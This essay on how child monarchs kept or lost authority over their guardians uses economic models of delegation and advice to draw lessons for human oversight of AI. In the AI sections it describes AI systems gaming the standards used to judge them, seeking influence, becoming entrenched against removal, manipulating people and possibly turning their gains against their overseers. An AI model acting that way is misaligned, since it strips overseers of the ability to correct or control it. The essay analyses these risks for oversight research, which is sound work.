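# How child rulers kept or lost real authority over their guardians, and what this implies for human oversight of AI

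## What a royal minority was, and what counts as keeping authority

A royal minority is the period in which a monarch is legally too young to rule in person. The child holds the crown, and letters and laws go out in the child's name, but adults govern. Those adults know more than the child and command more people, and for some years the child has no good way to check their work. Some guardians handed over power when the child grew up, but others kept it, and some child rulers lost their thrones or their lives. People who now oversee AI systems are in a partly similar position, because they have the right to decide but rely on advisers that increasingly know more than they do. Throughout the history of royal minorities, people tried to make that kind of arrangement safe for the weaker party.

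### How children came to hold thrones

Most child rulers came to the throne through primogeniture. Under this rule the eldest son succeeds whatever his age, so a king who dies young may leave the crown to a child. Medieval kingdoms could also let nobles elect the next king or pass the crown to the dead king's brother, and both methods tended to produce a grown man who could lead an army. Primogeniture still prevailed. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports that, across 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1800, primogeniture was associated with fewer civil wars at the death of a ruler and with longer-lasting dynasties.

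Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) argue in *Delivering Stability* that a ruler with no successor gives the nobles little reason to stay loyal, because he cannot reward them after he dies. But if he appoints a successor, that person has both the means and the motive to depose him. An eldest son is less of a threat because he is young enough to wait for the throne. However, if the father died early, the heir could still be a child when he became ruler.

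Kingdoms that elected their kings did not wholly avoid this, since people there still usually expected a son to follow his father, as the medievalist Robert Bartlett notes in *Blood Royal*. In 1152 the German princes passed over the late king's seven-year-old son and chose a thirty-year-old cousin, Frederick Barbarossa. The historian Emily Joan Ward, in *Royal Childhood and Child Kingship* (2022), finds that the chroniclers were more puzzled by the princes' decision to skip a king's son than by the boy's age.

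In History Today's *Minor Monarchs*, Ward counts nearly 100 emperors, kings and queens who succeeded before the age of 15 in Europe and Byzantium between 500 and 1500. Her Cambridge thesis, *Child Kingship in England, Scotland, France, and Germany, c.1050–c.1250* (2017), gives more than eighty child kings for the eleventh to fifteenth centuries alone, and adds in a note that under-age kings were if anything more common before that, especially if one includes boys whose fathers made them co-rulers. These statements are not quite consistent, since the two totals leave fewer than twenty for the first five centuries. Probably the counts treat co-rulers differently. Either way, a child came to a throne somewhere in Europe about once a decade, and more often than that after 1000. Children also came to thrones outside Europe. Ward mentions a Fatimid caliph who succeeded at six, a Japanese emperor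 at two and, in what is now Vietnam, an empress at seven.

Child heirs did become safer from rival relatives. After the Frankish king Chlodomer died in 524, his two young sons' uncles had them killed so that the boys could claim no share of power. By the eleventh century, Ward argues in History Today, youth was no longer a convincing reason to pass over an heir. Didier Lett, reviewing her book in 2023, attributes the shift to the victory of hereditary succession and primogeniture and to the exclusion of illegitimate sons, though he wonders whether people had also begun to take more notice of childhood as a distinct condition.

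### The people who governed, and their titles

Historians often call anyone who governed for a child a regent, but the word is an anachronism for the earlier cases. Ward's chapter *Guardianship, Regency and Legality* (2022) rejects it for anything before the fourteenth century. Earlier writers used various Latin terms, some for governing or administration and others for schooling or legal wardship, and mostly kept the vocabulary of *ruling* for the king himself. "Guardian" is the safer general word for anyone who governed on behalf of an under-age ruler or had charge of him. Strictly, a regent is a guardian who exercises the crown's powers generally.

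Titles mattered to the people involved because a title was a claim to authority. When the nine-year-old Henry III succeeded in England in October 1216, the chief man around him was William Marshal, earl of Pembroke. For two weeks Marshal appeared in royal letters as justiciar, the officer who ran the kingdom when a king was abroad. But Henry's father had already given that post to Hubert de Burgh, who was reluctant to give it up. After some debate, the lords settled on a new title for Marshal, *rector regis et regni*, governor of the king and the kingdom. Ward points out that no one held the title after Marshal, who died in 1219, so it never became an established office.

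In England, a protector had less power than a regent, as the lords who created the office intended. Henry VI became king in 1422, before he was nine months old. Parliament made his uncle John, duke of Bedford, "protector and defender" of the kingdom, and gave the same position to another uncle, Humphrey, duke of Gloucester, whenever Bedford was abroad. Gloucester later asked the lords how far his power extended. In their reply of March 1428, preserved in the *Parliament Rolls of Henry VI*, they wrote that they had devised a title for him which was "not the title of tutor, lieutenant, governor, or regent". It implied "a personal duty of attending to the actual defence of the land" against foreign enemies and rebels. They added that parliament would have specified any further power it meant him to have. Later English protectors used the title to cover much broader powers.

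Much of the authority the protector lacked in 1422 went to a minority council, a body of lords, bishops and officials that governs collectively while the ruler is under age. The rolls list seventeen councillors, including Gloucester. Scotland had set up such a council in 1255, when a letter in the name of Alexander III, who had just turned fourteen, appointed fifteen councillors and entrusted them with the government of the realm.

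The same letter gave those fifteen men the guardianship of the king's body. This is custody of the person, meaning physical charge of the child and the control it brings over where he lives and who can reach him. The people who have custody can also run the government, as they did in Scotland, or the two roles can be separated. In England, after Marshal's death, the boy stayed in the custody of Peter des Roches, bishop of Winchester, while de Burgh was responsible for attesting royal letters. Both men shared the wider direction of government with the pope's legate, Pandulph.

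Majority, the age or the declared moment at which a monarch may rule in person, is in practice the loosest of these terms. Ward shows that in the eleventh and twelfth centuries a boy king came of age at about fourteen. English lawyers then began to fix full age for a knight's heir at twenty-one, and the idea gradually spread from noble heirs to kings. Henry III's letters show the change. The earliest make grants until he has completed his fourteenth year, but from 1218 the usual phrase is "until our coming of age", which sets no date. Chroniclers variously put his lawful age in 1223, 1224 and 1227. The lords who held the lands of under-age heirs made money for as long as the wardship lasted, and Ward sees the same self-interest around child kings. So some of the people who stood to gain from a minority also had a say in when it ended.

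### Whose authority it was

In this sort of relationship, economists call the party on whose behalf something is done the principal, and the party who does it the agent. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A country's president has formal authority over the executive branch but real authority over only a small number of its decisions. A principal can keep all her formal authority and still lose real authority by approving whatever a better-informed subordinate recommends.

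A royal minority is roughly the extreme case of formal authority without real authority, because the ruler is an infant and the council makes the decisions. But minorities fit this description less neatly than they seem to.

Aghion and Tirole assume that a principal with formal authority may always overrule the agent, but a child king generally could not. Historians disagree about what this meant in law. Several have called child kingship a "legal fiction", in which everyone pretended that a king, being a king, was never under age. Ward accepts that boy kings issued documents and received homage in their own names, but shows that the clerks around them often did nothing to hide the child's incapacity. One German document of 1064 calls Henry IV "child king". In England, Henry III's guardians fixed a date before which he could not use the Great Seal, which authenticated the crown's most solemn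 acts, and controlled his power to grant land permanently. None of this seems to me to involve any pretence, and on this evidence the guardians were withholding part of the child's formal authority as well as exercising real authority themselves.

It is harder to say who the principal was. The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model prefers some projects to others and could, with effort, find out which is best. Henry VI at nine months had no view on the war in France, so even a faithful guardian could not carry out his wishes on it. Such a guardian could, however, keep the crown's powers intact for the adult the child would become. The limit on permanent gifts of land makes most sense as a way to do this, since it restricted the king as a child for his own benefit as an adult. It also suited every magnate who did not want a rival to get the land. It helped that people had begun to think of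 the crown as separate from the person who wore it. In France, churches were appealing to "the crown of the realm" in this sense by the reign of Philip II, around 1200.

Ward (2022), in *Ruling Children*, would object to treating a child king as if he were absent, and she has a good example. When a widow sued Dunfermline Abbey in the 1250s, the presence of the twelve-year-old Alexander III allowed the case to be settled, when he inspected an earlier charter himself and ordered someone to read it aloud. This is strong evidence that the king's presence gave an act its force, but much weaker evidence that he chose the outcome. Royal documents are a poor guide to who made the decisions, since Alexander's show him judging and granting alone from the age of eight.

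Older children had wishes of their own, and Edward III was already fourteen when he became king. The principal therefore changes during a minority. At the start it is an office that the guardians hold in trust, and by the end it is a young person who may not want what the guardians want. In between, parliaments, popes and dead kings (through their wills) also claimed to know what the crown required.

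### Three tests

"Keeping authority" can mean keeping the title, keeping the crown's powers intact, or actually making decisions. A ruler can succeed at one of these and fail at another, so each is worth scoring separately.

A ruler passes the survival test by keeping both life and crown. This test is the easiest to apply and the least demanding, because even a puppet can pass it. It is less informative when a ruler died of illness. Edward VI, for example, was still king when he died at fifteen, and his death is little evidence of whether his guardians would have let him govern.

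Guardians pass the test of restraint if they stayed within the powers they had been given or if someone could undo what they did. Either would leave the adult ruler with roughly what the child inherited. A greedy guardian who gives a friend a castle "until our coming of age" has done limited harm if the king can get the castle back. A later decree cannot bring back an executed rival or recover the money spent on a lost war.

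The test of handover is whether the ruler in fact governed after majority. A ceremony is not enough. Better evidence is that the ruler dismissed a former guardian, or enforced a decision that the old guardians opposed. An adult king who still follows his old guardian's advice because it is good looks, from outside, much like a king who has no choice. The difference shows only when he tries to refuse.

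The list leaves out peace in the kingdom because a realm may be quiet when one guardian has taken all the power, and some of the strife in a minority came from guardians watching each other. Much of the argument among historians has been about disorder, which matters for other purposes. Norman Reid described Alexander III's minority as "a decade of factional strife, corrupt government and external interference", while Ward insists that a child's succession did not inevitably lead to instability.

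### The main cases

The twelve rulers below supply most of the case histories. They are famous, several of them because something went wrong, so they are not typical and cannot show how often royal minorities failed. Ages are in completed years, or months for Henry VI. Chinese reckoning, which counts a newborn as one and adds a year at each New Year, makes the three emperors a year or two older. The last column lists the people who held most of the power, whatever their titles.

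| Ruler | Reign | Age at accession | Chief guardians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry III of England | 1216–1272 | 9 | William Marshal; then Hubert de Burgh, Peter des Roches and the legate Pandulph |
| Edward III of England | 1327–1377 | 14 | His mother, Isabella of France, and Roger Mortimer |
| Henry VI of England | 1422–1461, 1470–1471 | 8 months | The dukes of Bedford and Gloucester, with a council |
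| Edward V of England | April–June 1483 | 12 | Richard, duke of Gloucester |
| Edward VI of England | 1547–1553 | 9 | Edward Seymour, duke of Somerset; then John Dudley, duke of Northumberland |
| James V of Scotland | 1513–1542 | 1 | His mother, Margaret Tudor; the duke of Albany; the earl of Angus |
| Louis XIV of France | 1643–1715 | 4 | His mother, Anne of Austria, with Cardinal Mazarin |
| Louis XV of France | 1715–1774 | 5 | Philippe, duke of Orléans |
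| Christina of Sweden | 1632–1654 | 5 | Axel Oxenstierna and four other great officers of state |
| Kangxi emperor of China | 1661–1722 | 6 | Sonin, Suksaha, Ebilun and Oboi |
| Tongzhi emperor of China | 1861–1875 | 5 | Eight regents, briefly; then the dowager empresses Cixi and Ci'an, with Prince Gong |
| Guangxu emperor of China | 1875–1908 | 3 | The dowager empresses Cixi and Ci'an |

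## Why expertise gives an adviser real authority

### The twelve-year-old monarch

Child monarchs entered the debate about AI in 2019, as an example in a dispute over whether more capable agents are more dangerous to the people they work for. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described two ways people might gradually lose control to AI. In the first, AI systems get very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as raising profits or reducing complaints to the police, while people get less and less of what they actually wanted from companies and the police. In the second, some systems come to seek influence, game whatever standard people use to judge them, and become too entrenched to remove.

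The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that these are stories about agents, which economists have studied at length. An agent whom nobody can fully watch may earn more than it would take to hire him, an excess economists call an agency rent. Hanson expected rents and losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. As he read Christiano, the argument requires losses to grow so much faster that the principal, who hired the agent, ends up worse off than before. Hanson knew of no support for that in the literature. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as smart as an agent can be, yet they typically find modest rents.

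He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, "perhaps a king or queen", who needs people to manage a kingdom. He thought it "far from obvious" that the child would on average do worse with smarter agents, and suspected it would do better.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, answered with real child rulers. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, who probably had him killed. The dowager empress Cixi put the Guangxu emperor under house arrest. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the ten-year-old Athitayawong reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong picked these cases because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often such betrayals happened, but his main point does not depend on their frequency. Economists mostly study agents whom courts and rivals would punish for serious betrayal. Armstrong argued that agents who can get away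 with it will betray their principals as much as they can, and that Hanson's optimism therefore assumes that institutions or rivals will be able to restrain powerful AI.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature that Hanson had appealed to and asked several contract theorists about it. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that takes advantage of a less sophisticated individual. Most of the models also assume that a court will enforce any contract the parties sign and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. These models therefore exclude principals who have failed to foresee a way the agent could ruin them.

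Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether he expected unusually large rents, and he did not. He worried that AI systems would accumulate ordinary gains until they had more influence than humans, and that they might then use that influence against humans. Agency models do not cover how agents use what they earn. Carlier and Davidson noted that if an agent spends her earnings on a gun and shoots the principal, this is very bad for the principal but does not count as agency rent.

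Hanson objected that he had said only that the burden of argument lies with anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the agents economists know, not that the literature was strong evidence against Christiano. He added that anyone can complain about any theory's assumptions, and that economists hear this particular complaint constantly. He also said that real principals fail to foresee things all the time, and that if this explained much of what goes wrong with ordinary agents, economists would have had good reason to model it.

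That argument is good for builders and fund managers but seems to me much weaker for kings, because the evidence comes mostly from places where the injured party can sue. Hanson himself lists hidden actions, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate among the things that make agents hard to manage. A child king had all three problems: he could not see most of what his guardians did, he had a limited number of uncles to choose from, and the uncles could strike a bargain with each other. So Hanson chose an example that his literature covers badly. Carlier and Davidson argued that people would promptly stop using AI systems if they could not enforce contracts with them, but a child king could not stop using guardians. They also thought that kings killed by their protectors, and leaders killed by their guards, were a closer analogue to many AI risks than the usual economic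 models, and that somebody should work out what the main risk factors had been.

### How knowing more turns into deciding

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal from real authority, and their model shows how much control a principal loses by knowing less than her agent. In the model, several possible projects look alike until someone investigates. At least one would be a disaster for the principal, so she will not choose without information. With some effort, she has probability E of learning what all the projects are worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent has probability e of learning their worth.

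If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because their interests overlap enough that it is likely to be better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the agent is.

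Suppose a young king understands one question in ten and his guardian understands nine in ten, so that E = 0.1 and e = 0.9. The guardian gets his way when he understands the question and the king does not, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of all cases. The king decides in 0.10 of cases, and neither knows enough to act in the remaining 0.09. If the king studies until he understands half the questions, E rises to 0.5 and the guardian's share falls to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The king has full formal authority both before and after he studies, since he may reject any proposal.

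How much this matters to the king depends on how far the two of them want the same things. Let B be what the king gains from his own favourite project, and let α be the fraction of B that he gains on average from the guardian's favourite. Aghion and Tirole take α to be above zero and at most one. Leaving aside the cost of the king's own effort, his expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

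With B set at 100 and e at 0.9, the formula gives these payoffs:

| How far interests agree (α) | King informed 1 time in 10 | King informed 5 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82.9 | 90.5 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.1 | 18.1 | 54.5 |

Study gains the king less than 8 points when his guardian nearly shares his aims, and more than 36 when the guardian mostly does not. It is therefore worth checking up on agents roughly in proportion to how little one trusts them. The table also shows that an ignorant ruler can do well with the right guardian, since the ignorant king in the top row does better than the educated king in either of the other two.

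The table slightly overstates the benefit of study because it holds the guardian's effort fixed. In the model, the agent works harder when he expects to get his way, so a principal who interferes more gets less initiative from him. If the king's new knowledge discourages the guardian so much that e falls from 0.9 to 0.6, then with α at 0.9 the king's payoff is 77, less than the 82.9 he had when he knew almost nothing. Aghion and Tirole call this a trade-off between loss of control and initiative. They also list other things that shift real authority towards subordinates without changing formal authority, including urgent decisions, overloaded superiors, and having several superiors instead of one.

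An agent can also choose whether to help the principal learn. Let β be the fraction of his best payoff that the agent gets when the principal's favourite project goes ahead. A subordinate gains by helping the principal investigate only if β is greater than e. A guardian who understands nine questions in ten therefore gains by sharing what he knows only if the king's choices would give him more than nine-tenths of what he could get from his own. The better informed the guardian, the harder that condition is to meet. An agent who holds formal authority always gains from a better-informed principal, because the principal cannot use the information to overrule him. This suggests, uncomfortably, that a guardian who feels secure in his powers may be a better teacher than one who expects the king to overrule him.

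In an intermediate arrangement, the agent acts without asking, and the principal can stop him afterwards with some difficulty. Aghion and Tirole compare this to a president whom a legislature can impeach. The principal will intervene only when the damage outweighs the difficulty of reversing it, so small abuses go uncorrected. A king who cancels his guardians' grants when he comes of age is in this position.

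### A veto that nobody obeys

All these results assume that a principal who says no gets obeyed. Aghion and Tirole cite an older definition by Herbert Simon, under which a boss has authority over a worker only if the worker permits it, and only within what Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". That permission was often in doubt when a monarch was a child, but it rarely is in a modern firm, because the board can fire a manager who defies it.

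With the same numbers, suppose that the guardian's favourite project harms the king as much as the king's own favourite would help him, so that α = −1. This value is outside the range that Aghion and Tirole consider, but it fairly describes a guardian who wants the throne. If the king knows this about his guardian, and people obey his refusals, he can refuse everything he does not understand. He then gets his way in the one case in ten that he does understand, so his expected payoff is 10. If nobody obeys his refusals, the guardian does as he likes whenever he is informed, and the king chooses only when the guardian is not. The king's expected payoff is then 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = −89.

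On these figures, Hanson and Armstrong are both right about their own cases. When α is positive and people obey the principal, a more capable agent always helps. With α at 0.5, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the ignorant king's payoff from 32.5 to 50.5. When α is −1 and nobody obeys him, the same rise in ability lowers his payoff from −45 to −89. Whether a more capable agent helps or harms the principal depends on what the agent wants and whether anyone will enforce the principal's refusal.

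The German sociologist Max Weber, whose account of legal authority Aghion and Tirole took as their starting point, doubted that even adult rulers could count on obedience. Officials do not own their offices, but they can still control much of what the state does. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, Weber described the political master as a "dilettante" facing trained experts, whether that master was a monarch, a parliament or a whole people. He thought officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret. In his view, an absolute monarch was, if anything, worse placed than most. His example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees against serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

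Frederick was an adult who commanded one of the best armies in Europe, but he relied on his officials both to carry out his orders and to tell him whether they had done so. A ruler who knows less than his officials may not know when to refuse their proposals, and he may not find out if they go ahead after he refuses.

### What a biased adviser can tell a ruler

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser proposes a project and the ruler accepts or rejects it. Often, though, a ruler wants a number from an adviser, such as how many soldiers to send or how much tax a province can bear. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this kind of advice. The adviser knows the true state of affairs and the ruler does not. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the ruler then decides.

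A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who is known to always want a little more of something, such as military spending, than the decision-maker does. Suppose the right size for an army lies between 0 and 1, with every size equally likely, and the adviser always wants it 0.05 larger than the king does. If the king believed whatever number he heard, the adviser would add 0.05 to the truth. The king knows this, but if he subtracted 0.05 to correct for it, the adviser would add 0.10 instead, and so on. The two therefore cannot sustain exact, honest reporting.

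Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the rule for this simple case: each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last, so at most three fit between 0 and 1, with cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47. The adviser can therefore credibly tell the king only whether the threat is small, middling or large.

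The adviser must have no reason to lie at a cut-off, and this determines where the cut-offs fall. Suppose the true value is exactly 2/15, so the adviser wants the king to choose about 0.183. If he reports the lowest range, the king picks its midpoint, about 0.067. If he reports the middle range, the king picks 0.3. Both choices are equally far from what the adviser wants, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. If the ranges were all the same length, he would exaggerate whenever the true value was near the top of one.

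The top range covers more than half of all cases. An adviser with a known taste for large armies can be fairly exact when he says that the threat is small, since this goes against his own preference. When he says that the threat is large, the king learns little more than that it is not small. Advice also gets coarser quickly as interests diverge. With a bias of 0.01 the adviser can distinguish seven ranges, but with a bias of 0.1 he can distinguish only two, and once the bias reaches 0.25 the king learns nothing at all. (Crawford and Sobel's original proof contained mistakes, but Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired it and the theorem stands.)

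The king could also let the adviser decide. In the example with a bias of 0.05, the adviser would always choose an army exactly 0.05 too large. If the king decides for himself using the adviser's three-way report, his typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.13, so he would do considerably better by handing over the decision. I think this explains more about real authority than anything a scheming guardian might do, because the king gives up the decision without anyone usurping it or lying to him. He does so because trying to keep it makes the advice worse.

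A second adviser could change this. Wolitzky describes a ruler who hears from two advisers who both know the truth. If they agree, he believes them, and if they disagree, he takes a decision that both of them hate. Each then has a reason to tell the truth as long as the other does. Wolitzky warns that this may not be realistic, because it requires a decision that both advisers dislike and that the ruler could reasonably take. The advisers must also be unable to agree on the same lie beforehand, and two men who had governed a kingdom together for years would have had many chances to do so.

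### Advisers who can replace the ruler

The agent cannot become the principal in any of these models. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, point out that economists take it as given who the principal is, but a dictator cannot. Unless a third party has both the strength and the interest to back the rightful principal, an agent may be able to take the position for himself. He may have little choice, since a minister who resigns from a dictator's service can end up in prison or dead.

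A ruler who foresees this danger may prefer a less able minister. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed why in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, an outside plotter approaches the ruler's vizier, or chief minister, who must decide whether to betray the ruler. A competent vizier is better at judging which plotters are strong enough to win, so he knows when he would gain from betrayal.

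Suppose, for illustration, that half of all plotters could win, that a vizier who joins a winning plot gains 10, and that one who joins a losing plot loses 12. A vizier who cannot tell strong plotters from weak ones loses 1 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. A vizier who can tell joins every plot that will succeed, and the ruler falls half the time. But if the ruler is so secure that only one plotter in twenty could win, even the well-informed vizier almost always stays loyal, and the ruler benefits from his talent. The weakest rulers therefore have the most reason to choose mediocre ministers.

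Such a ruler cannot easily buy loyalty instead, because he may go back on a promised reward once the danger has passed, and he can punish a traitor only if he survives the treason. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression can make matters worse. It reduces the threat to the ruler but makes losing power worse for him, so he puts even more weight on loyalty. His decisions also get worse, because better-informed subordinates cannot stop them.

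In the model by Gehlbach and his colleagues, the threat comes from the minister himself, who may seize power, and the ruler can choose to have no minister. Rulers in this model mostly choose ministers of middling competence. Gehlbach calls this the Molotov Principle, after Stalin's right-hand man, who was less capable than Trotsky. A highly competent ruler can safely appoint a highly competent minister, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power. A ruler who doubts that he could win a contest for power may appoint nobody, because he would have to give a minister more to prevent a coup than the minister's help is worth. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin of Uganda, who often served as his own minister of defence.

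A child king is about as weak in this sense as a ruler can be. By this reasoning he should have had no chief minister, but he could not do without one. He usually didn't choose his guardians either. That was left to mothers, lords, bishops and dying fathers, who had interests of their own. They could have tried to protect the boy by picking a dull guardian, but a dull guardian would have served him less well. In the figures above, with α at 0.5 and an ignorant king, the king loses 18 of his 50.5 points if his guardian understands half the questions instead of nine in ten. A dull guardian could also lose a war. It would be better to keep the able guardian and make it harder for him to take over, if anyone could find a way to do that.

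### Which decisions to hand over

Another option is to hand over only some decisions. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) work out when it is rational to delegate to an AI system whose beliefs and values the principal does not fully know. They consider how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the options and problems open to it.

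They first ask what it would take for a principal to delegate every decision to an agent, whatever the decision turned out to be. If the agent certainly shares her values, the answer is a condition called total trust. Under total trust, whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. This must hold for every quantity and amount, so total trust fails if there is even one topic on which she would second-guess the agent.

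When values may differ, the condition is stricter. If the principal learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent would have to share every preference she then had between acts. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as near-perfect alignment. They derive the condition for perfectly rational agents whose beliefs can be analyzed, and they expect opaque AI systems to be harder to trust.

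Delegating one kind of decision requires far less. Their example is a principal who must bet on whether it will rain and has no idea either way. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent. She knows that these forecasts are far too cautious, because rain is certain when the agent says 60 per cent and impossible when it says 40. She should let the agent handle any bet on rain, whatever the stakes, although she would disagree with it about some of them. If a ticket that pays 1 when it rains is priced at 0.90, an agent that says 60 per cent will refuse it, while she would know that it was a sure win. But she would know this only after hearing the forecast, and if she had to decide without it, she would do no better than the agent.

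Better information does not always make up for different values. In another example, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob has ruled out one of the three values, but he also has a stake, unknown to Alice, that makes opening the box worth either 4 more to him than to her or 3 less. By my arithmetic, Alice averages about 1.92 if Bob decides, so she should keep the decision, though the difference is small. The scoring rule that Herrmann and colleagues use, which also penalises missed opportunities, favours Alice keeping the decision by a wider margin.

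An adviser's greater reach can instead favor delegation. Suppose Alice and Bob think alike and want the same things, but Alice will face one of three boxes and Bob one of five, and his two extra boxes contain only gains. Alice expects about 0.67 from her own boxes and 1.9 from Bob's, so she should delegate even if Bob charges a fee, as long as it is less than the difference of about 1.23. Reach was likewise a large part of a regent's usefulness, since an experienced duke could raise an army or negotiate a treaty and a boy of nine could not. Herrmann and colleagues note that greater reach can also make things much worse if the added options are worse. For AI systems, they mention sophisticated manipulation, which a human principal might not have been able to attempt.

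Giving a regent general powers is close to delegating every decision to him. In 1422 the English lords delegated only one kind of decision to the duke of Gloucester, the defence of the realm, and in 1428 they told him that he had no wider power. On this theory their approach was better, because they only had to judge whether Gloucester would defend the kingdom better than the alternatives. They could believe that he would even if they thought him greedy and ambitious.

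Herrmann and colleagues analyse each act of delegation as a single choice and leave sequences of decisions to later work. This gap in the theory matters a good deal for kings, and probably for AI, because some decisions affect who makes the next one. For instance, a guardian who may appoint the royal household formally has only a narrow power over cooks and grooms, but he can use it to decide who gets to speak to the king.

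## Custody of the king's person

Control of the household mattered because royal commands came from wherever the king was. In April 1062 Anno, archbishop of Cologne, invited the eleven-year-old Henry IV of Germany to look over a boat on the Rhine. Once the boy was aboard, the crew rowed away. Henry jumped into the river, but a nobleman pulled him out and Anno took him to Cologne. Henry's mother, the empress Agnes, had governed for him until then, and losing custody of him cost her control of the government without a battle.

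Anyone who lived beside a child king could obtain letters in his name and keep away anyone who might have told him to refuse. People elsewhere could not tell whether he had given an order freely or been told what to say. Thomas Magnus, an English envoy in Scotland, wrote in May 1525 that the thirteen-year-old James V could not read a letter in English without help and could compose only what his councillors told him. *Gavin Dunbar, Archbishop of Glasgow and Chancellor of Scotland*, a prize essay on the king's tutor, quotes the letter and points out that English may have been unfamiliar to a boy who spoke Scots and took his lessons in Latin. Even if James could read, the letter is good evidence that he depended on the people around him.

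The keeper also had the law on his side, since an army that came to free the king looked like an army in revolt against him. The keeper could even make the king approve of his own capture. When Lord Boyd seized the young James III of Scotland in 1466, he asked the boy in front of parliament whether he was displeased. James said he was not, and Boyd became governor.

### The rule against the heir

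The most dangerous person to have charge of a child was the one who would inherit if the child died. English lawyers had long recognized this danger in disputes over ordinary land. *Glanvill*, a legal treatise of the late 1180s, said that nobody suspected of having a claim to an inheritance should have custody of the heir. The rule applied to land held in socage, that is, for rent or other fixed services. If a child inherited such land from his father, the nearest relative on his mother's side took charge of the land and the child; if it came from his mother, a relative on his father's side did so. Land could pass only to relatives on the side it had come from, so the guardian could gain nothing by the child's death.

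Sir John Fortescue, who had been Henry VI's chief justice, defended this rule around 1470 in *In Praise of the Laws of England*. Roman law generally gave guardianship to the nearest relatives in the order in which they would inherit, which Fortescue compared to handing a lamb to a wolf. Three centuries later, William Blackstone's *Commentaries* set out the Roman lawyers' serious argument that the next heir will take the best care of an estate that may one day be his. Blackstone replied that they had forgotten how much the heir stood to gain from the child's death.

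The Roman lawyers were concerned with the child's estate, and Blackstone with the child's safety. An heir has good reason to maintain an estate he may inherit, but he also stands to gain if the child dies. It makes sense, then, to let him manage the estate and to give custody of the child to someone else. No English court applied the socage rule to the crown, but several kingdoms arrived at roughly this division. In England in 1422, Henry VI's uncles Bedford and Gloucester, who were next in line to the throne, received responsibility for the defence of the realm. The care of the baby king went to Thomas Beaufort, duke of Exeter, whose family Henry IV had barred from the succession.

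### Dividing the work

William Marshal separated custody of the king from government in 1216 for a more practical reason. Kate Norgate's *The Minority of Henry the Third* (1912) takes the story from a verse biography that flatters him. Marshal said he was past eighty and too feeble for the task, and urged the earl of Chester to take it instead. He gave way only when the pope's legate offered him remission of his sins. He then told the lords he would have to travel constantly to defend the borders and did not want to drag a small boy around with him. He asked for someone to keep Henry III "somewhere at ease". The legate left the choice to him, and he picked Peter des Roches, bishop of Winchester, who had already been bringing the boy up and, like Marshal, could not inherit the throne.

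Marshal and des Roches had not settled whether des Roches held the boy in his own right or on Marshal's behalf. When Marshal was dying in April 1219, he entrusted the king and the kingdom to God, the pope and the new legate, Pandulph. According to Archontology's *Death of King John and Succession of Henry III*, des Roches protested as the king's guardian, but Marshal's son handed Henry to Pandulph in front of the assembled lords. Des Roches remained the king's tutor, apparently until Henry turned fourteen in October 1221. By then Pandulph had resigned, and Hubert de Burgh, who had shared the government with Pandulph and des Roches, took control of it.

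Des Roches had charge of the king for five years but did not gain control of the kingdom. This was probably partly because the transfer of 1219 took place in public, with a papal legate ready to receive the boy and lords present who would have noticed a refusal.

Charles V of France planned to separate custody of his heir from government of the kingdom. In August 1374 he fixed the majority of French kings at fourteen, in an ordinance catalogued in *Illuminierte Urkunden*. In October he arranged that if he died before his son reached that age, his eldest brother, Louis, duke of Anjou, would govern as regent. The queen, Jeanne de Bourbon, would be guardian of the children, together with her brother the duke of Bourbon and the king's youngest brother, Philip, duke of Burgundy. Charles also set aside the revenues of Normandy and of districts around Paris for the guardians, so that they would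 not have to ask the regent for money.

This careful arrangement gave Anjou, who was next in line to the throne after the king's sons, control of the kingdom but not custody of the boys. Two of the three guardians came from the mother's family, as Fortescue would have advised, and could not inherit the throne.

But the plan depended on particular people, and the queen died in 1378. When Charles died in September 1380, his son Charles VI was well short of fourteen. *Ordonnances des Valois* notes that Anjou took the regency in the Parlement, the kingdom's chief court. He wanted wider powers than the ordinance gave him, and the other dukes resisted. They compromised by making Anjou regent only until the coronation, which they brought forward to early November. After that the boy would rule in name, with his uncles' advice. Burgundy and Bourbon kept charge of him.

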